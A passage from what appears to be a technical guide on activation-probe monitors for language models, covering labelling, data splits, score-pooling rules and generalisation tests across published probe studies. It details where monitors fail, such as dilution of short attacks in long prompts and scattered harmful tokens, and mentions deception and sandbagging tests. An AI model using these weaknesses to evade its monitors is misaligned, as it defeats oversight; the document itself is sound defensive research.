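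Training a detector on data from the monitored model doesn't by itself ensure that it works on new kinds of data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that open models told under pressure in 12 settings, then trained the models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, and combining more datasets didn't help. These detectors were fine-tuned language models, and the researchers acknowledge that methods based on activations might do better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that deception probes fail on new data only because the lies didn't come from the monitored model.

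### When labellers disagree

People often label the same example differently. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. A developer who hired three labellers could easily have got either label, depending on whom they hired.

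The raters were giving their own judgement of safety, whereas labellers for a monitor are supposed to apply a written definition. That should reduce this kind of disagreement but can't remove it where the wording is open to interpretation. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations, warns that researchers still need better ways to tell whether disagreement comes from sincere differences of belief or from careless rating, badly designed tasks or poor examples.

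The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. Suppose labellers A and B judge the same 100 exchanges:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 12 | 6 |
| A: harmless | 4 | 78 |

They agree on 90 exchanges, so the observed agreement is 0.90. A calls 18% of the exchanges harmful and B calls 16% harmful. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "harmful" with probability 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.0288 and "harmless" with probability 0.82 × 0.84 = 0.6888, for a chance agreement of 0.7176. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

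κ = (0.90 − 0.7176) / (1 − 0.7176) ≈ 0.65

The correction matters because harmful examples are usually the minority. If A had marked every exchange harmless, A and B would still have agreed on 84 of them, but kappa would have been 0. On a set where each labeller marks half the exchanges harmful, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa measures only agreement, so two labellers who share a misunderstanding can score a perfect 1. The ten disagreements are more useful than the score. If seven of them concern employees copying work files to personal storage, the definition needs another sentence. If they have nothing in common, the labellers probably need more time or better training. If reasonable people still disagree after that, the developer can keep the split as a soft label. The lynching-tree conversation would get a label of about 0.64 if the unsure raters were left out.

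Language models increasingly do the labelling, and they disagree with people too. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies by a simple signal, such as a model changing its answer after the user expressed an opinion. They then had GPT-5 relabel each case using its full background, which changed about 25% of the labels. Some of the apparent sycophantic lies were probably random changes of answer. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples but only six of the ten from games. The researchers say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

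### What wrong labels do to a false positive rate

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 exchanges labelled harmless, and 5% of those labels are wrong, so 50 of the exchanges are really harmful. The probe has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 of the 50 harmful exchanges and 9.5, on average, of the 950 harmless ones. The developer counts all 49.5 as false alarms and reports a false positive rate of 4.95%, almost five times the real one. In general, if e is the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong:

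measured FPR = (1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR

A better probe scores worse on this measure, and one that made no mistakes would have a measured false positive rate of 5%. To get a measured rate of 1%, a developer would have to raise the threshold until the probe detected fewer than one in five harmful exchanges.

Mislabelling harmless exchanges as harmful distorts the results less than the reverse. If 5% of the exchanges labelled harmful are harmless, the measured true positive rate falls from 80% to about 76%. Developers who have time to check only some labels carefully should therefore start with the test examples labelled harmless.

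This calculation assumes that the mislabelled exchanges are typical harmful ones. In practice most will lie near the boundary, where the probe flags fewer of them and the distortion is smaller. The worst case is a labelling mistake that is also made throughout the training data. The probe then learns not to flag those exchanges, and the measured false positive rate looks fine, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

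Small sets of hard negatives are especially sensitive to labelling errors. Nearly all the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for short hard negatives are multiples of 1/149, which suggests that the test set held 149 prompts and that their selected probe, with an error rate of 6.71%, flagged ten of them. If 5% of the labels were wrong, about seven of the prompts would really be attacks. The probe would probably flag six of those, so only four of the ten alarms would be false, and the corrected error rate would be just under 3%. Experts assigned the labels, so 5% may be too high, but Kramár and colleagues do suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results in their study.

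An audit of the labels can begin with the probe's apparent false alarms, because wrong labels there distort the measured false-alarm rate most. It should also include a random sample of the exchanges the probe did not flag. Otherwise the developer will correct only the labelling errors that made the probe look worse, and will not find the bad actions that both the labels and the probe missed.

### Keeping sources apart

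The last step is to divide the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing the threshold, and a test set. Splitting them at random is usually a mistake. If a language model has written 20 versions of each of 100 attack requests, a random split will put versions of almost every request in both the training and test sets. The probe can then do well on the test set by recognising reworded requests from the training set.

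The developer has to decide what counts as a source and keep all the data from each source in the same split. Checkervarty kept conversations and opening user messages from appearing in both the validation and test data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues split their data by person. Their test set of about 7,000 exchanges came only from red-teamers (people paid to look for weaknesses) none of whose work appeared in the training data. This guards against a probe scoring well because it has learned one person's habits of phrasing.

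Kramár and colleagues also split their data by product, training on ordinary traffic from one Google product and using traffic from another for validation and testing. Within the second product, they validated on prompts unrelated to coding and tested on coding prompts. A threshold chosen on one kind of traffic therefore had to work on another, as it would have to after release.

Training and evaluation data can overlap even when the developer intends to keep their sources separate. Kramár and colleagues built their long attack prompts by inserting short attack requests into large amounts of code. They found that 1,711 of the 2,147 prompts contained a request already used to train the probes, and removed those prompts, leaving 436. Their summary of sample sizes still lists all 2,147, split between validation and testing, but nearly all the error rates they report are multiples of 1/231, so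 the tests probably used a smaller, filtered set.

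## Training the probe and combining its scores across tokens

A developer gives a whole exchange one label, but a probe scores every token. In a harmful exchange of 10,000 tokens, the harm may lie in only ten of them. *Safe responses matter* (2026), a paper on safety filters, points out that a harmful output doesn't make every token in it harmful. The paper treats this as multiple-instance learning, a kind of machine learning in which people label a bag of items as a whole but not the individual items.

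The developer has to choose a rule for combining the token scores. The rule determines which tokens' scores the label pushes up or down during training, and what sets off an alarm when the probe is in use. It also determines whether a text belongs to the category because of its overall character or because of one passage, which the written definition may have left open.

### Rules for combining scores

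In these formulas, sⱼ is the probe's score w·xⱼ + b at token j, and n is the number of tokens. The simplest rule takes the mean:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation, so a developer can average each text's activations and train on one list of numbers per text, which takes little compute. But every harmless token dilutes the averaged score.

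An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent tokens more weight:

Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

The final score is the highest value that E reaches. With α = 0.5, the latest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so tokens more than about ten places back have almost no effect. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule because averaging over long prompts diluted the signal from short dangerous passages. They changed only the scoring, applying the sigmoid to each token's score before updating E, and still trained the probe on averaged activations. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier they tested, while the EMA probe did at least as well as a classifier that used three times as much compute as the smallest one.

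Attention weighting lets training decide which tokens should count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first converts each activation xⱼ into a shorter list yⱼ. The probe then computes a weighted average:

score = a₁(v·y₁) + … + aₙ(v·yₙ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / (exp(q·y₁) + … + exp(q·yₙ))

Here v·yⱼ measures how harmful the token looks, and q·yⱼ determines how much it counts. Training sets both v and q. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their outputs.

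This rule takes little compute to apply while a text is still growing, even though each new token changes all the weights. The probe needs to keep only two numbers per head, the current average A and the total Z of the exponentials so far. When a new token arrives, the probe adds exp(q·y) to Z and then moves A towards v·y by the fraction exp(q·y)/Z.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces each head's weighted average with its highest value. For H heads:

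score = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

Each head can pick a different token. With a single head, the result is the maximum token score. "Max pooling" can also mean taking the maximum of each number in the activation separately across tokens, so the resulting list may combine numbers from many tokens and not match any one token's activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses the term this way and notes that max pooling is more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

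The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It averages the scores in every window of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

score = maxₜ (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w

McKenzie and colleagues believe they were the first to use this rule for activation probes. They set the window length w to 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens and weight the tokens within each window by attention.

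### Ten harmful tokens in 10,000

Suppose a probe scores ordinary tokens at −2 and harmful ones at 4, and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. An attack contains 9,990 ordinary tokens and ten consecutive harmful ones. A harmless text of the same length contains one token that scores 5, perhaps a technical term that sounds dangerous.

| Rule | Attack | Harmless text with one stray score |
|---|---|---|
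| Mean | −1.994 | −1.999 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 3.99 | 1.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | 4 | −1.3 |

The mean misses the attack, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help much because the two texts' means differ by only about 0.005. The maximum catches the attack but also flags the harmless text, which scores higher, so no threshold can separate them. The EMA flags both at a threshold of 0 but would separate them at 3. The rolling mean classifies both correctly at 0 because the nine ordinary tokens around the stray one lower its window's average.

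Using the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring high enough to trigger a false alarm. A harmless text of 100 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 10%. At a million tokens, a false alarm is almost certain.

Attention weighting can fail on long texts for the same reason as the mean. Suppose training has made q·y 5 higher for harmful tokens than for ordinary ones, so that each harmful token gets about 148 times as much weight. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the ten harmful tokens get 94% of the weight and the score is about 3.7. In the prompt of 10,000 tokens, the ten harmful tokens get 13% of the weight and the score is about −1.2.

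The rolling mean can also fail, because it relies on harm coming in passages about as long as the window. If the ten harmful tokens were scattered through the text, the highest-scoring window would contain only one of them and average −1.4, slightly less than the harmless text.

### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long prompts combined a short request with large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained nearly all the probes only on short prompts and conversations, and chose the thresholds without long prompts. For each type of probe, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

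| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 4.70% | 3.28% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
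| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 7.04% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed almost every long attack but only 13.69% of short ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Poor training may therefore have made the linear probe look worse in general, but it can't explain why the probe did so much worse on long prompts than on short ones, whereas dilution can.

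In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and raised no alarms on long harmless prompts. This is also consistent with dilution, but not with their claim that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long contexts.

MultiMax and the EMA caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 8% and 14% of the long harmless prompts, respectively. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts. One would expect this if each extra token or head adds another chance of a stray high score.

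The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1% of long harmless prompts, but the study doesn't establish that this design is the best. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 designs. When they resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the final AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. Both beat the linear probes in every resample. The AlphaEvolve search also independently produced rules resembling MultiMax, which is some further evidence that taking a maximum helps.

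Training the attention probe directly on long prompts gave an overall weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, but took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the system has to keep loading them in pieces. A better rule for combining scores achieved nearly the same error without training on long prompts.

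None of this solved the problem of hard negatives. Across all the probes and prompted models, false positive rates on short hard negatives ranged from 4.70% to 25.50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a prompted language model, had the highest. Rates on multi-turn hard negatives ranged from 1.64% to 75.41%, but they are all multiples of 1/61, so this test set probably held only 61 conversations. The rates also depend on how the researchers set the thresholds. When they gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the selected probe flagged only 2.01% of short hard negatives, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks, up from 8.58%.

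The study monitored only prompts, and a prompt is complete before the probe has to classify it. A response arrives one token at a time, and a monitor meant to interrupt it can't wait until the end to find the highest-scoring window. We therefore don't know from this study whether the selected probe would flag a harmful response early enough, or how many false alarms it would raise over a long harmless one. We also don't know whether a probe trained on prompts would work on activations from text that Gemini writes.

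### Scoring a response while the model writes it

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed their probe for this setting. At each token, it computes a score z from the activations of all layers. In training, it then averages the 16 most recent scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the term "sliding-window mean" for the average of the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. One stray high score raises this mean by only a sixteenth of the amount by which it exceeds the other scores, so the mean is high only if several consecutive tokens score high for harm.

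Training next compares each average with the label of the whole exchange and computes a penalty ℓₜ. The penalty is ln(1 + e^(−z̄ₜ)) if the label is harmful and ln(1 + e^(z̄ₜ)) if it is harmless, so it is small when the score agrees with the label. The total that training tries to reduce is a weighted sum:

L = Σ wₜ·ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

The weights are the softmax of the averaged scores, so windows the probe scores as more harmful count more. The constant τ controls how much more they count. If τ is very large, all windows count equally, and if it is close to zero, only the highest-scoring window counts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set τ to 1.

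The same harmless opening can occur both in exchanges that stay harmless and in exchanges that later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's predicted probability of harm for that opening towards 0.5, and softmax weighting prevents this. Take a harmful exchange with three windows, where two cover a harmless opening and score −4, and one covers the harmful part and scores 3. With equal weights, the total penalty is 2.70, almost all of it from the opening, so training would raise the opening's scores. With softmax weights, each opening window gets less than 0.1% of the weight and the last one gets 99.8%. The total penalty is then 0.056, and training leaves the opening's scores almost unchanged.

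Now suppose the same three scores occur in a harmless exchange, so the score of 3 is a mistake. Equal weights would give a penalty of 1.03, while softmax weights give 3.04. The larger penalty is deliberate. If a monitor interrupts responses, one false alarm blocks everything that would have followed, so averaging with many correct scores shouldn't hide a single confident mistake.

The weights always add up to 1, so a harmful exchange in which every window scores low still counts in full. Training then mainly raises the score of the window that already scores highest, whether or not that window contains the harm. The window may just contain a run of technical terms that are more common in the harmful examples than in the harmless ones.

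Once the probe is in use, an EMA replaces the sliding window, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not try training with the EMA, because the sliding window already worked well.

#### What the ablations found

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They tested the resulting probes on their red-teamers' roughly 7,000 exchanges about CBRN weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An attack counted as successful if a language model graded the complete answer as harmful and the probe never raised an alarm.

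The probe without smoothing or softmax weighting let the most attacks succeed. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens was better than much shorter or longer ones. Training on the highest probability reached so far resembles how a monitor that stops a response behaves, but it did worse than the smoothed softmax method, possibly because only the highest-scoring position affects the weights at each training step. Moving gradually from ordinary per-token training to this maximum also did worse.

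About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers. It did better than a language-model classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one built from Haiku 4.5. But people had recorded the attacks beforehand and could not adapt them to this probe. The test also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it didn't cover prompts as long as Google's. An alarm at any point counted as a successful defence, so the figure doesn't show how much of a harmful answer the user could read before the probe stopped it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method of counting may underestimate the success rate.

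The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. Such requests are rare in general chat, so a chemist could see far more false alarms than the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat suggests.

### Keywords and sustained evidence

In a follow-up study, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute false alarms on scientific requests partly to the rule for combining scores. They point out that Anthropic's training data already included many benign scientific examples. They argue that softmax weights and maxima both let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result, which encourages a probe to rely on keywords. Cunningham and Wei worked on both this study and the original probe.

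He and colleagues keep the 16-token windows but train on the average of the eight highest window scores. Training has to raise all eight scores for exchanges labeled harmful and keep them low for those labeled harmless. They also add a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary widely within a harmless exchange, which discourages isolated spikes. Applying this penalty to harmful exchanges as well made results worse, because an attack may consist of a request in one place and further details in another.

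The rule favours a sustained passage over a short burst, but it doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the exchange. The windows overlap, so the top eight can all come from a single run of 23 tokens. A single token with an extreme score raises all 16 windows that contain it.

The study also compares Google's and Anthropic's approaches on the same data. The figures below are log-space AUROCs, which emphasise performance at low false positive rates, on exchanges about chemical weapons:

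| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Sliding-window mean with softmax-weighted loss | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Eight highest windows, plus the penalty | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

Anthropic's method did better than Google's here, but the CBRN exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, and Google had designed its probe to handle prompts hundreds of times longer. The improvement from the new method is clear for Qwen, but for Llama it is about as large as the variation between training runs. He and colleagues report that, across their CBRN tests, the method raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% relative to strong baselines.

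The new probe still made more mistakes on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Suspicious vocabulary appears throughout these conversations, so a rule based on sustained evidence can't distinguish an expert at work from someone planning an attack.

### Which layers to read

Kramár and colleagues read one layer halfway through Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B by testing an early version of their probe on held-out data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that probes reading fewer layers consistently let more attacks succeed than probes reading all of them. Kramár and colleagues did not test an all-layer probe, so it's unclear how much the extra layers would help with cyber misuse or long prompts.

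Reading every layer adds little computation when the probe is in use, but it complicates training. A single layer's activations are small enough to save on disk, which lets researchers try many designs quickly. Using 46 layers of equal width means storing and loading 46 times as much data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to rerun the language model during training than to move saved activations, and they trained several probes at once on each new set of activations.

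A developer must also choose which numbers to read within a layer. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Most earlier probes read that total, but He and colleagues got better results by reading the outputs before they were added. On chemical weapons, probes on the MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 percentage points of log-space AUROC. On biological weapons, the best alternative was the attention output for two models and the MLP output for the third, with gains of 1.5 to 3.6 points. They chose the type of activation for each subject based on these results, so their main results may slightly overstate how well the probes perform.

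### When the whole text matters

The mean sometimes works well, despite the Gemini results. When McKenzie and colleagues compared similar rules for detecting high-stakes situations, attention weighting, the mean and a softmax-weighted average did best. Using only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best rules only on a set of medical records, perhaps because individual words in such records are enough to show that the stakes are high.

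McKenzie and colleagues suggest that stakes usually depend on the context of the whole conversation. Their attention probe can give a single word too much weight. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". The probe can also give a harmful request too little weight. Placing a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary lowered the score.

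False statements in long answers are more like attacks hidden in code, since one wrong sentence is enough to make the answer count as false. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors for such errors using one label per answer. Taking the maximum gave the highest average AUROC in all six tests on long answers. On one model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points for answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024. The longer test also used different prompts and had a different mix of labels, so length may not account for the whole increase.

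A developer who changes the rule for combining token scores after training should test the probe again with the new rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token of each text but scored the texts by the maximum over all tokens. This lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. In the Gemini study, a probe trained with attention weighting but scored by the maximum flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 8% for a probe trained with the maximum. But a probe trained with rolling means had a slightly lower overall error when scored by MultiMax than when scored by rolling means, although the results varied more between training runs.

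He and colleagues' method improved on Anthropic's by at most about one percentage point on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, and another method did slightly better than both. He and colleagues suggest that the texts, which averaged only about 300 tokens, left less room for sustained evidence, and that the category was broad and loosely specified, with no experts to check it. They did not test these explanations separately. A developer could get some evidence about a category by asking labellers to mark the words that made them call an exchange harmful. If they usually mark the same short passage, a rolling mean over about that many tokens is a sensible starting point. If they can't point to any passage, the probe probably needs to take the whole text into account.

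## Testing whether the probe has learned the category

A probe can score well on its test set without detecting the category if something else in the data correlates with the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose 90% of the harmful examples in a dataset have an angry tone, but only 10% of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects only angry tone would have a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.90. Testing it on new examples from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because tone would correlate with the label there too.

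The developer can expose the shortcut by testing the probe on examples where anger doesn't predict harm. If every harmful example has a harmless counterpart in the same tone, the anger probe gives both the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5. If the original proportions are reversed, so that most harmful examples are polite and most harmless ones are angry, its AUROC falls to 0.10.

Different shortcuts need different tests:

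| Possible shortcut | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Hard negatives on the same topic | Far more false alarms than on ordinary traffic |
| Tone or length | Matched pairs that share both | The harmful text scores higher in only about half the pairs |
| Particular words | Comparison with a classifier that only counts words | The probe does no better |
| Dataset source | Leaving one whole dataset out of training | A large drop from the ordinary test result |

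Google's Gemini probe flagged hard negatives, in this case harmless security questions, much more often than ordinary coding prompts. This is a weakness, but it doesn't prove that the probe relies on topic alone, since hard negatives also lie closer to the category's boundary. Matched pairs are a more specific test, but they cover only the properties the developer thought to match. Holding out a whole dataset doesn't require the developer to guess the shortcut in advance, because anything unique to that dataset, from its formatting to its recurring phrases, is left out of the training data too.

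### A probe for high-stakes situations

McKenzie and colleagues used several of these tests on their probe for high-stakes interactions. They had GPT-4o label the examples without giving it their own definition, which refers to substantial real-world consequences. Instead, they asked it to use its prior knowledge, score each text from 1 to 10 for stakes, and give its confidence on the same scale. In practice, GPT-4o's understanding of "high-stakes" therefore defined the category.

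GPT-4o also wrote the training data. It first produced pairs of situations that shared a subject, a group of people and a type of impact. One pair is about teachers, students and the environment. In the high-stakes situation, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and in the low-stakes one, pupils lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a short text for each situation, keeping the tone, language, style and approximate length the same within each pair. This produced about 8,000 texts in English, French, German and Hindi, each around 20 to 200 words long, in casual, polite, angry and vulnerable tones.

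These pairs control for tone and length but not for vocabulary, since a plea about toxic waste and a question about compost share few words. Early versions of the data contained many telltale words, so the researchers used a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, to find and remove the worst examples. They report that such a classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes. A probe could evidently have labelled most of the training examples correctly from vocabulary alone.

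The researchers then checked the properties they had varied on purpose. They trained the probe on one subset, such as texts in one language or one tone, and tested it on the others. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

The harder test used six datasets that other people had made for other purposes:

| Dataset | Contents | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, many involving harmful requests | 2,984 |
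| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

Across the six outside datasets, average length ranged from 23 tokens in Aya to 804 in ToolACE, compared with 99 in the synthetic data. The probe on Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these datasets, down from above 0.99 on synthetic test examples. The researchers also trained another simple classifier on word statistics from the same synthetic data, and it did far worse on the outside datasets. So the probe had learned something more general than a list of alarming words, though individual words could still distort its scores. Calling an injury a "minor wound" could lower the score even when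 the stakes were high, and so could phrases like "responsible money laundering".

The errors also varied by dataset. On the mental health posts, the probe raised false alarms on very short texts such as "What's the schedule?". In ToolACE, it missed cases where the stakes depended on who was using the system. For example, looking up a share price is routine for most people but can be high-stakes for a company that uses it to make trades.

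The figure of 0.916 probably overstates how well the probe would rank real traffic. The researchers dropped every text that GPT-4o had scored between 4 and 7, so the test sets contain few borderline cases. They also checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on 20 samples from each dataset. People agreed with GPT-4o on about 87% of them and with each other on only 78%. On Aya, where many examples require cultural knowledge, two people agreed just 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance. The probe's AUROC there was still 0.90, which shows that it can reproduce GPT-4o's judgement, but people agreed too little to establish that the judgement is right.

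#### The comparison with language models

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe with language models prompted or fine-tuned to do the same job. The probe beat models with about 1 billion parameters and was roughly level with those of 8 to 12 billion. Prompted Llama 3.3 70B did better than the probe, with a mean AUROC of 0.929. Another table in the paper gives 0.970 for the same model, and 0.916 instead of 0.877 for the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the exact ranking is uncertain. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe caught 43%.

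The claimed million-fold reduction in computation comes from counting operations. One of the best probes needs 2 × 8,192, or 16,384, operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, around 980,000 times as many. The ratio is about 120,000 for a 1-billion-parameter monitor and 8.5 million for a 70-billion-parameter monitor. All these figures exclude the computation needed to produce the activations and for training.

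Replacing the monitor with a probe cuts the monitor's computation a million-fold, but cuts the whole system's computation much less. The 70-billion-parameter model being monitored uses about 140 billion operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter monitor adds 11% to that, so replacing it with a probe cuts the total by about a tenth. Prompting a second copy of the 70-billion-parameter model as the monitor would roughly double the total, so using a probe instead would cut it by about half.

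### Is a high-stakes situation a bad action?

In the high-stakes text of the chemical plant example, someone asks how a small town can gather evidence of illegal dumping before the damage becomes irreversible. The probe is meant to flag this request even though the person is trying to stop a crime, so the category isn't one of bad actions.

High stakes could still be a useful proxy if models misbehaved more when more was at risk. McKenzie and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o rate the stakes in five sets of deception tests given to Llama 3.3 70B. The ratings rose with deception in a set of prompts that invite lying and in tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The ratings had no clear relation to deception in a role-playing set or in MASK, the honesty test. In the fifth set, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, higher ratings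 went with less deception. The researchers suggest that the model became more likely to report a violation as the violation's scope increased.

On MASK, the ratings tracked whether the prompt put the model under pressure much better than whether the model gave in, so the label itself reflects the situation more than the model's conduct. McKenzie and colleagues suggest combining a high-stakes probe with probes for other concepts, because an exchange that is both high-stakes and deceptive calls for a different response from one that is only high-stakes.

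### Leaving out one dataset at a time

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on datasets that weren't used to train it, which many studies don't do. For example, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes to detect harmful content in three public datasets and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. The training and test examples for each score came from the same dataset, so the scores don't measure how well the probes would work on a new dataset.

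Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes for probes that detect malicious prompts. The category covers harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email that an agent reads. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets for the main results. Fomin trained a logistic regression on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

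On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears in both the training and test data. When whole datasets were held out for testing instead, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Four models from three families all scored above 0.99 in the ordinary test, and their AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165 when whole datasets were held out.

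Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Probe trained on other examples from it | Dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples, but most of the gaps are too large to be explained by that. The Enron dataset consists entirely of harmless business emails, so the false positive rate is one minus the accuracy. A probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8% of the emails, while a probe trained without any flagged 17.4%, which would be intolerable in an office.

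Results on an unfamiliar dataset were also hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in an agent's tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama probe caught 43%. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes scoring above 98% on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

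#### Why the scores drop

Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes had learned superficial patterns. In Fomin's collection, a probe could learn a shortcut, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Identifying the source of one of those prompts is enough to label it, and a separate classifier identified the source of a prompt from the raw activations 89.1% of the time. But single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap, which averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain substantial shares of both kinds of prompt.

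Fomin looked for shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight in classifiers trained with one dataset left out. A weight that stays about the same suggests that the feature indicates malice in general, while one that collapses or changes sign depended on a particular dataset. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign. Stricter or looser cut-offs would give counts from 7 to 28.

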